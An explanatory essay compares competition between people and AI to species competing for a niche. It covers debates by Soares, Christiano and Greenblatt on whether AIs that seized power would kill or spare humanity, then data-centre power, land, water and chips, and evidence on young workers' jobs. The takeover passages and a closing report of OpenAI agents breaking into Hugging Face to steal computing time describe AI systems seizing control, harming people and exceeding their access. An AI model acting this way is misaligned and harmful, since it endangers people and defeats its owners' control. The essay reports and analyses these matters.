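With no supply in space, people outcompete the machines because they can live on less. A modest supply in space lets the machines persist too. When space offers four times as much as Earth, overlap falls by more than half, but the machines become so numerous that they leave too little on Earth for people to survive. If the machines drew on Earth at half the rate at which they draw on space, they would leave 53 per cent of Earth's supply, and people would survive. The abundance of energy in space, which Bardi relies on, can therefore hurt people unless something also reduces the machines' use of Earth.

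### Would slight concern be enough?

Soares had argued much the same in *But why would the AI kill us* (2023), where he considers an AI that is completely indifferent to people. It could use both the Sun and the living things on Earth, and it would have a reason to remove people because they might build a rival superintelligence. Like Korinek, he cites the decline of working horses, and adds that the horses that remain are there because some people like them.

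Soares also recalled, without checking, that burning a square metre of the living world yields about ten times as much energy as a day of sunlight on it. That is roughly right for land, but an AI that had the Sun's output would gain little by burning life on Earth. All the plants on Earth contain about 450 billion tonnes of carbon, and burning them would release as much energy as the Sun emits in less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

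Paul Christiano, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, replied that the argument needed numbers. He guessed that killing everyone would give an AI between a trillionth and a billionth more resources. Most of the loss from sparing people would come from delay, because growing as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat, and avoiding this might take about a month longer. The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated that the expansion of the universe puts about one part in five billion of it out of reach each year. A month's delay would then put about one part in 60 billion out of reach.

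Christiano argued that even a slight preference for or against human survival would outweigh so small a gain in resources. A trillionth of humanity's income is about 100 dollars a year, and people spend far more than that on preserving the environment and on respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist. He thought training could easily leave an AI with slight concern for the civilisation that made it. He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50 per cent.

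Soares answered that his post covered only an indifferent AI. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something vaguely like humans, but expected it to satisfy that concern with an improved imitation of them. Neither man thinks the size of space would protect people from an AI that did not care at all. They disagree about how likely such an AI is, and about whether slight concern would extend to the people actually alive.

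Readers of Yudkowsky continued this dispute. One objected that people would be less like someone asking for a gift than like the founder of a small company who loses it in a hostile takeover and asks to keep the 77 dollars a year it used to pay. Another replied that an AI might care about people a little but not enough to keep them alive. If it would pay a dollar for someone's survival while taking apart the planet that provides air and food, that dollar may not buy a replacement.

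Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by Ryan Greenblatt, gives rough probabilities for these steps. He thinks AIs that had seized power would be about 85 per cent likely to have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, either because they cared or because other powerful beings would reward them. In perhaps a fifth of cases that motive would not be enough, for example because the AIs were impatient, were racing one another or never got round to such a minor aim. After adding other causes, such as killing during the takeover, he estimates a 25 per cent chance of extinction and expects about half of all people to die. He calls the notes low-effort, and the figures are guesses. A reader who shared much of his reasoning put the chance of even slight concern at no more than 10 to 15 per cent, which would make extinction the likely result.

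An AI that cared only slightly about humans might also preserve very little. Greenblatt points out that keeping people in a shelter would take fewer resources than preserving Earth, and storing them as computer simulations would take fewer still. In either case, people would persist with hardly any of their present range.

### Reserves, trade and rival AIs

People already set land aside for species that cannot bargain for it. But Lucas Joppa and Alexander Pfaff found in 2009 that protected areas in most countries are on land that is higher, steeper and farther from roads and cities than average. Reserves are easiest to keep on land that nobody badly wants, like the poor Californian soils where native plants persist. Earth would be a reserve of this kind only if it were inconvenient for machines, as Bardi expects. If they still needed its mines and factories, preserving it would mean giving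 up resources they could use.

People might instead keep their place by being useful to AI. Bardi suggests that living cells could remain the best source of some organic compounds, which would give AI a reason to keep Earth's climate stable. Soares replies to arguments of this kind that a capable enough AI could rearrange the same matter into a better trading partner. Another suggestion is that an AI could spare people, at little loss to itself, to show other superintelligences that it does not betray those who helped it. This works only if the other superintelligences think people can be betrayed.

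Moravec hoped that many AIs would restrain one another, and there is some precedent among rival states. In 1959 the United States, the Soviet Union and ten other countries agreed to use Antarctica only for peaceful purposes, and a 1991 protocol banned mining there. But Antarctica was costly to exploit and had no native people. Spain and Portugal also settled a rivalry by treaty in 1494, by dividing between themselves lands where other people lived.

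Rivalry could also make an AI lose much more by showing restraint. Suppose two equally large AIs double in size every month, and one pauses for a month to avoid damaging Earth. It ends up half the size of the other, so its share of the total falls from a half to a third. That is a loss of a third of its share, whereas a single AI would lose only one part in 60 billion from the same delay. Christiano considered conflict between AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Soares disagreed because he expects one AI to gain a decisive lead before any long struggle for resources.

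### Before the machines leave

Even if machines eventually lived in space, they would start on Earth. Once they could build and power themselves without people, they might grow on Earth for years before space could supply most of their needs. Christiano thinks industrial growth ruining the climate is a more plausible danger than a Dyson sphere.

Heat alone could do this. Civilisation uses about 20 terawatts of power, nearly all of which ends up as heat. If machines used nuclear power to raise this to 1,280 terawatts, which is only six doublings, the extra heat would be about 2.5 watts per square metre of Earth's surface. That is close to the warming effect of all human activity up to 2019. Solar panels on Earth avoid most of the problem, since the sunlight they collect would mostly have become heat anyway, but they take up land.

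Launching industry from the Moon would help, because escaping the Moon takes about 1/22 as much energy per kilogram as escaping Earth. But the first lunar factories would have to come from Earth. Moravec imagined robot companies being subject to laws and taxes by about 2050 and expanding freely in space only from about 2100. Bardi calls the competition for land transient but does not estimate how long it would last. If it lasted for decades, humans could lose most of their farmland and most of their population before the machines moved to space.

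## Electricity, land and work in 2025 and 2026

Almost all AI runs in data centres, which are large buildings full of computers. They use the same power grids, land, water supplies and chip factories as everyone else. Nobody has measured niche overlap between people and machines, but researchers have measured how much of each input data centres use, how some prices have changed, and whether people in jobs that AI can partly do are finding less work.

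### Electricity and household bills

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* gives 485 TWh for 2025 and projects 950 TWh for 2030.

| Year | Data-centre use (TWh) | Share of world electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 415 | 1.5% |
| 2025 | 485 | about 1.7% |
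| 2030 (projected) | 950 | about 3% |

Data centres accounted for roughly a twelfth of the increase in electricity use in 2025. This share is calculated from growth rates in the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, which were 17 per cent for data centres and 3 per cent for all electricity. According to Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026), industry, household appliances and commercial buildings were still the main sources of growth. AI's share is smaller than the data-centre share, which also includes computers that stream films and process payments. But AI-focused data centres used 50 per cent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and the IEA expects their use to triple by 2030.

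The energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. Total energy use has not fallen, because people use AI more and give it longer tasks, some of which take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. Needing less energy per task makes AI a stronger competitor, as a low R* does for a species.

Data centres use a small share of the world's electricity, but they can still raise local prices because they cluster and power grids are regional. The effect depends on what it costs to serve them. Suppose a grid costs 100 million dollars a year to run and sells 1 TWh, so each kilowatt-hour costs 10 cents, and a data centre buys another 0.5 TWh. If the grid has spare capacity and its costs rise by only 30 million dollars, the price falls to 8.7 cents, because the data centre shares the cost of the existing wires and power stations. If the grid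 has to add capacity and its costs rise by 80 million dollars, the price rises to 12 cents.

Most studies of past American electricity bills have found that data centres had an effect close to zero. *Have data centers raised your electric bill?* (2026), from EPRI, a research institute funded by electric utilities, estimates that data centres modestly lowered retail rates between 2015 and 2024, and that doubling their capacity cut residential prices by about 4 per cent. Researchers at Rutgers (2026) estimated an increase of about 1.84 dollars a month after allowing for income, which could be due to chance. When they repeated the analysis for whole utilities, the level at which rates are set, they estimated an increase of 35 cents a month, or a fall of about two dollars if larger utilities were given more weight. Neither figure was statistically significant.

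The main exception is PJM, the grid that covers all or part of 13 states, including Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market. PJM pays power stations to be available when demand peaks, and sets the payment by auction. Between the auctions for 2024/25 and 2025/26, the price rose from about 29 to 270 dollars per megawatt-day. E3, a consultancy that has worked for a data-centre developer, attributed about half of the increase to growth in demand, most of it from data centres. A second E3 review, *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), cites a Georgia Tech paper that found a small rise in rates after a county's first data centre opened.

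These studies mostly cover years with spare capacity, and much of their data predates the construction boom. Utilities also pass on costs slowly, and the Rutgers team found hints of higher bills four or five years after a data center opened, though not at the level of whole utilities. Latitude Media's *Studies say data centers don't raise rates. Does it matter?* adds that shortages of turbines and transformers make it more expensive to meet new demand. So data from the past decade are weak evidence about the next few years in places where supply is tight.

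### The Texas pause

By August 2026 companies had asked to connect 474 gigawatts of new demand to the Texas grid, about 90 per cent of it for data centres. Casper (2026), in *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*, counts more than 1,800 projects and reports that the state's demand peaked at a record 91 gigawatts on 22 July. If all the data centres in the queue ran continuously, they would use about 3,700 TWh a year, nearly eight times as much as all the world's data centres used in 2025. Most of them will therefore never be built, but the grid operator has to work out which ones will be.

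On 3 August Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered regulators to approve no more connections for data centres until they had audited every project. Developers must disclose their expected use of power and water, their tax breaks and their owners (Texas Public Radio, *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers*, 2026). The state's grid operator, ERCOT, postponed its first study of large connections. On 21 August, Walton's *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December* (2026) reported that officials thought the pause could affect ERCOT's long-term demand forecast. New York had imposed a year-long halt in July.

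The Texas order may not apply to sites that generate all their own power, or to the roughly 50 counties outside ERCOT's grid, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). Developers who build gas plants on site avoid the interconnection queue, but they compete with other buyers for gas turbines, and turbine orders rose by 70 per cent in 2025.

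In Texas, the people who might lose electricity to data centres elect the official who can prevent that, whereas spotted owls have no comparable way to stop barred owls from hunting.

### Land, water and memory chips

Data-centre buildings take up little land, but generating their power could take much more. A large solar farm produces about 10 watts per square metre of site, averaged over the year. If solar farms had supplied all the electricity that data centres used in 2025, they would have covered about 5,500 square kilometres, or 1/9,000 of the world's farmland. In 2030 they would cover about 11,000 square kilometres, which is less than a tenth of the land on which American farmers grow maize for fuel and far short of the planet-wide coverage that Bardi imagines.

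Competition for land is sharp only near good grid connections and fibre-optic cables. In Prince William County, Virginia, Amazon paid about 700 million dollars in 2025 for a site where a housebuilder had planned some 500 homes, so people looking for a house there lost out.

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres consumed about 66 billion litres of water for cooling in 2023, around 3 per cent of what the country's golf courses use. Generating the data centres' electricity consumed about twelve times as much water as cooling them. Their share of local water use can be far higher. In The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centres were taking more than a quarter of the city's water by 2021. Towns seldom auction their water, so data centres rarely outbid households for it, but a large new user leaves less for a dry year. According to IBTimes UK's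 *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections*, this is a concern in Corpus Christi, which has had persistent droughts.

Memory chips are the clearest case of AI outbidding other uses. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked chips and takes about three times as much silicon as ordinary memory for the same capacity. Both kinds come largely from the same three manufacturers. As these companies shifted production to high-bandwidth memory, ordinary memory became scarce and expensive for makers of phones and personal computers. In December 2025 one of the three, Micron, announced that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand. The IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory to last until at least the end of 2027. Losing a bid for memory chips is much less dangerous than losing one for food or water, because people can live without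 the chips and manufacturers can build more factories.

### How economists measure overlap in work

For most people, work is the resource that gives access to all the others. It consists of tasks that someone will pay for, and AI can now do some of them. Economists measure this overlap as task exposure, most often with a measure that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024. It uses O*NET, an American government database that lists the tasks in each occupation. Human raters and GPT-4 judged whether a language model could halve the time each task takes without lowering the quality. A task scores 1 if the model could do this alone, 0.5 if it would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's exposure is the average over its tasks. If a job has 20 equally important tasks, of which 8 score 1, 6 score 0.5 and 6 score 0, its exposure is 11/20, or 0.55.

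Exposure resembles a list of the foods that two species could both eat. It covers what AI could do under good conditions, as the fundamental niche does for a species, but not whether the work is scarce. Suppose AI halves the time a bookkeeper needs for a report, and the price halves too. If customers buy three times as many reports, bookkeepers work 50% more hours than before. If customers buy only one and a half times as many, bookkeepers work 25% fewer hours, even though the exposure score is the same.

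The AI company Anthropic publishes a measure that is closer to a realised niche. It records which tasks people bring to its Claude models, and whether they hand the task over or use the model to help them do it. Handing a task over is closer to competition, while getting help can make a worker more valuable.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, applied both measures to the payroll records of 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month and sorted occupations into five groups by exposure. From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (0.89/1.10 is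 0.81). In July 2025 the gap was 15 per cent. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers, and total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 4 per cent, against 6 per cent overall.

Firms hired fewer young people for these jobs, but they did not dismiss more of them. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to Claude. Base pay hardly changed, so young people were losing openings rather than taking lower wages. In the English plantation, the red squirrels that lost out to greys were also the young ones.

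Brynjolfsson and his colleagues say these patterns may or may not be effects of AI, and other economists have offered rival causes. Iscenko and Millet (2026) argued that an earlier version of the study had misdiagnosed the problem. Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, and jobs exposed to AI had boomed during the pandemic. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changes the estimates. The boom explains part of the fall, but by November 2022 young people's employment in exposed jobs had already returned to its pre-pandemic level relative to other jobs, and it has since fallen by about another 17 percentage points.

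Remote work is a more serious rival explanation for the fall in junior hiring. Managers find it harder to train and supervise beginners at a distance, and the jobs people can do from home are largely those AI can help with. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Considered separately, AI exposure and suitability for remote work each predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires by 2025, of about 5 percentage points for occupations two standard deviations higher on the measure. When they analysed both together, the effect of remote work remained, while that of AI shrank sharply and was often statistically indistinguishable from zero. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026) describes similar findings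 by the economist Joshua Mask. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied Lambert and Schindler's method to the payroll data, AI exposure still predicted a decline, so the disagreement probably comes from the data or from how each team defined a junior worker.

Two further checks weaken the case for a large AI effect. Controlling for education reduces the estimated gap between the most and least exposed occupations from 18 to 9 percentage points, though this is hard to interpret because AI may replace the very knowledge that universities teach from books. In a national survey by the US Census Bureau, the gap from 2022 to 2024 was about 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero, compared with 13 points in the payroll sample over a similar period. The payroll sample has a higher share of large firms and exposed jobs than the country as a whole.

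Study results from other countries also conflict. *Après ChatGPT, moins d'embauches pour les juniors, quels risques pour l'avenir ?* (Bertheau, 2026) describes a large fall in permanent hiring in French jobs exposed to AI. *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics) covers a Canadian study in which hiring fell more where exposure was low.

| Country and age group | Measure | More exposed jobs | Less exposed jobs |
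|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 22–25 | Employment, November 2022 to June 2026 | −11% | +10% |
| France, 21–29 | Permanent hires since late 2022 | −28% | −8% |
| Canada, 15–29 | Hiring rate, 2022 to 2026 | −6% | −18% |

In Germany, the ifo Institute found that full-time employment of people aged 20 to 24 in occupations highly exposed to AI fell 14 per cent after the third quarter of 2022, from about 279,000 to 239,000, while total employment in those occupations rose slightly. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) cites this finding alongside a study by Eurofound, an EU agency, which grouped occupations by how much their workers actually use AI. Hiring slowed across the EU after 2022, but by similar proportions for young and older workers, and the share of young recruits entering jobs with heavy AI use rose from 27.7 per cent in 2019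 to 30.3 per cent in 2025. The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people have had more trouble finding work in exposed occupations, but that the risk of unemployment in those occupations began rising in 2019, well before ChatGPT's release.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examines Americans aged 22 to 25 with a new degree in the summer of 2026, a group in which any effect of AI on employment should be easiest to see. Their unemployment did not rise unusually compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same after including those who wanted a job but had stopped looking or not yet started.

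AI could be closing off some jobs without greatly reducing total employment. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer but takes a job in a hospital office is still employed. Similarly, green anoles moved up into the canopy when brown anoles took the lower trunks. In the payroll sample, total employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by only about 2 per cent. The evidence fits a modest loss of entry-level openings in a few occupations, possibly caused in part by AI, rather than a general loss of work.

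### The comparison with horses

In the United States, engines at first increased demand for working horses, which Korinek cites as a precedent. Railways carried goods between towns, but horses were needed to haul the goods to and from the stations, so the number of horses and mules rose from about 4 million in 1840 to more than 26 million in 1915. Later engines could do the horses' own jobs.

| Year | Horses and mules on US farms | Tractors on US farms |
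|---|---|---|
| 1915 | 26.5 million | 25,000 |
| 1930 | 19 million | 920,000 |
| 1945 | 12 million | 2.4 million |
| 1960 | 3 million | 4.7 million |

The decline in horses averaged nearly 5 per cent a year. In 1915 American farmers used about 90 million acres, roughly a quarter of the land they harvested, to grow feed for horses and mules. Tractors burned petrol, so the two barely overlapped in diet. Tractors displaced horses because they did the same work, and work was the only reason most farmers had for feeding horses. A competitor can therefore displace a population that depends on its work for food, even if the competitor doesn't consume the same food.

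Horse numbers later recovered somewhat. A 2017 survey for the American Horse Council counted 7.2 million horses, of which about 3.1 million were for recreation, 1.2 million for shows, 1.2 million for racing and half a million for work such as herding cattle. Most horses now serve customers who specifically want a horse, so a better machine is no substitute. People may also specifically want human nurses and priests.

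The comparison between people and horses fails in several ways. Horses owned no land, so when their work lost its value they had no other claim to food. People can own property, but it protects them very unevenly, since the poorer half of American households own only about 2.5 per cent of household wealth. People can also vote for pensions and taxes, and have already won pauses on data centres. Farmers decided how many foals to breed, so horse numbers followed profit more closely than human births do.

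Unlike horses, people are also customers. A farmer could replace every horse and still sell the wheat, but if most people lost their incomes, many of the companies that now pay for AI would lose their customers. Firms as a group therefore have a reason to want people to have money, but a single firm has much less reason, because its own workers buy only a small part of what it sells.

### Who is competing with whom

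For now, human work remains essential to AI, which is one of Korinek's conditions for avoiding displacement. The most advanced AI chips come mostly from one company in Taiwan, TSMC, which depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. People mine the metals, build the power stations and replace the parts that fail. The IEA notes that data centres have become too expensive for technology companies to finance alone, so their growth depends on investors expecting a profit, which in turn depends on customers. Over the past year the major AI providers reported three times as many active users and five times as much revenue. If people stopped doing all this, the existing machines would wear out within years and not be replaced.

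In this respect AI is more like maize than a grey squirrel. Maize cannot scatter its own seeds and would soon disappear if people stopped sowing it, yet it covers about 2 million square kilometres, much of which was once forest or prairie. The people who lived on that land lost it to others who wanted to grow maize. Likewise, a household in Virginia that pays more for electricity because of a data centre is competing with the people who use the AI and the companies that sell it. So is the family that wanted one of the 500 homes. Most young people whom firms did not hire lost out because a manager with a new tool available made a decision about costs.

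A person who is outbid can lose just as much, and demand from a rich country's chatbots could in principle price a poor country out of fuel. But disputes between people have familiar remedies. Regulators can make data centres pay for their grid connections, as Abbott had told those in Texas to do earlier that summer, and governments can tax the profits and spend the money on those who lost. These remedies work because the machines have an owner who can be billed and can switch them off.

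Competition with AI itself would begin when systems could obtain electricity and repairs without an owner's consent, or when owners could no longer stop them. No country lets an AI system own property. The closest case so far was a theft of computing time in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. The theft lasted only days, and the agents used machines that people had built and were paying to run.
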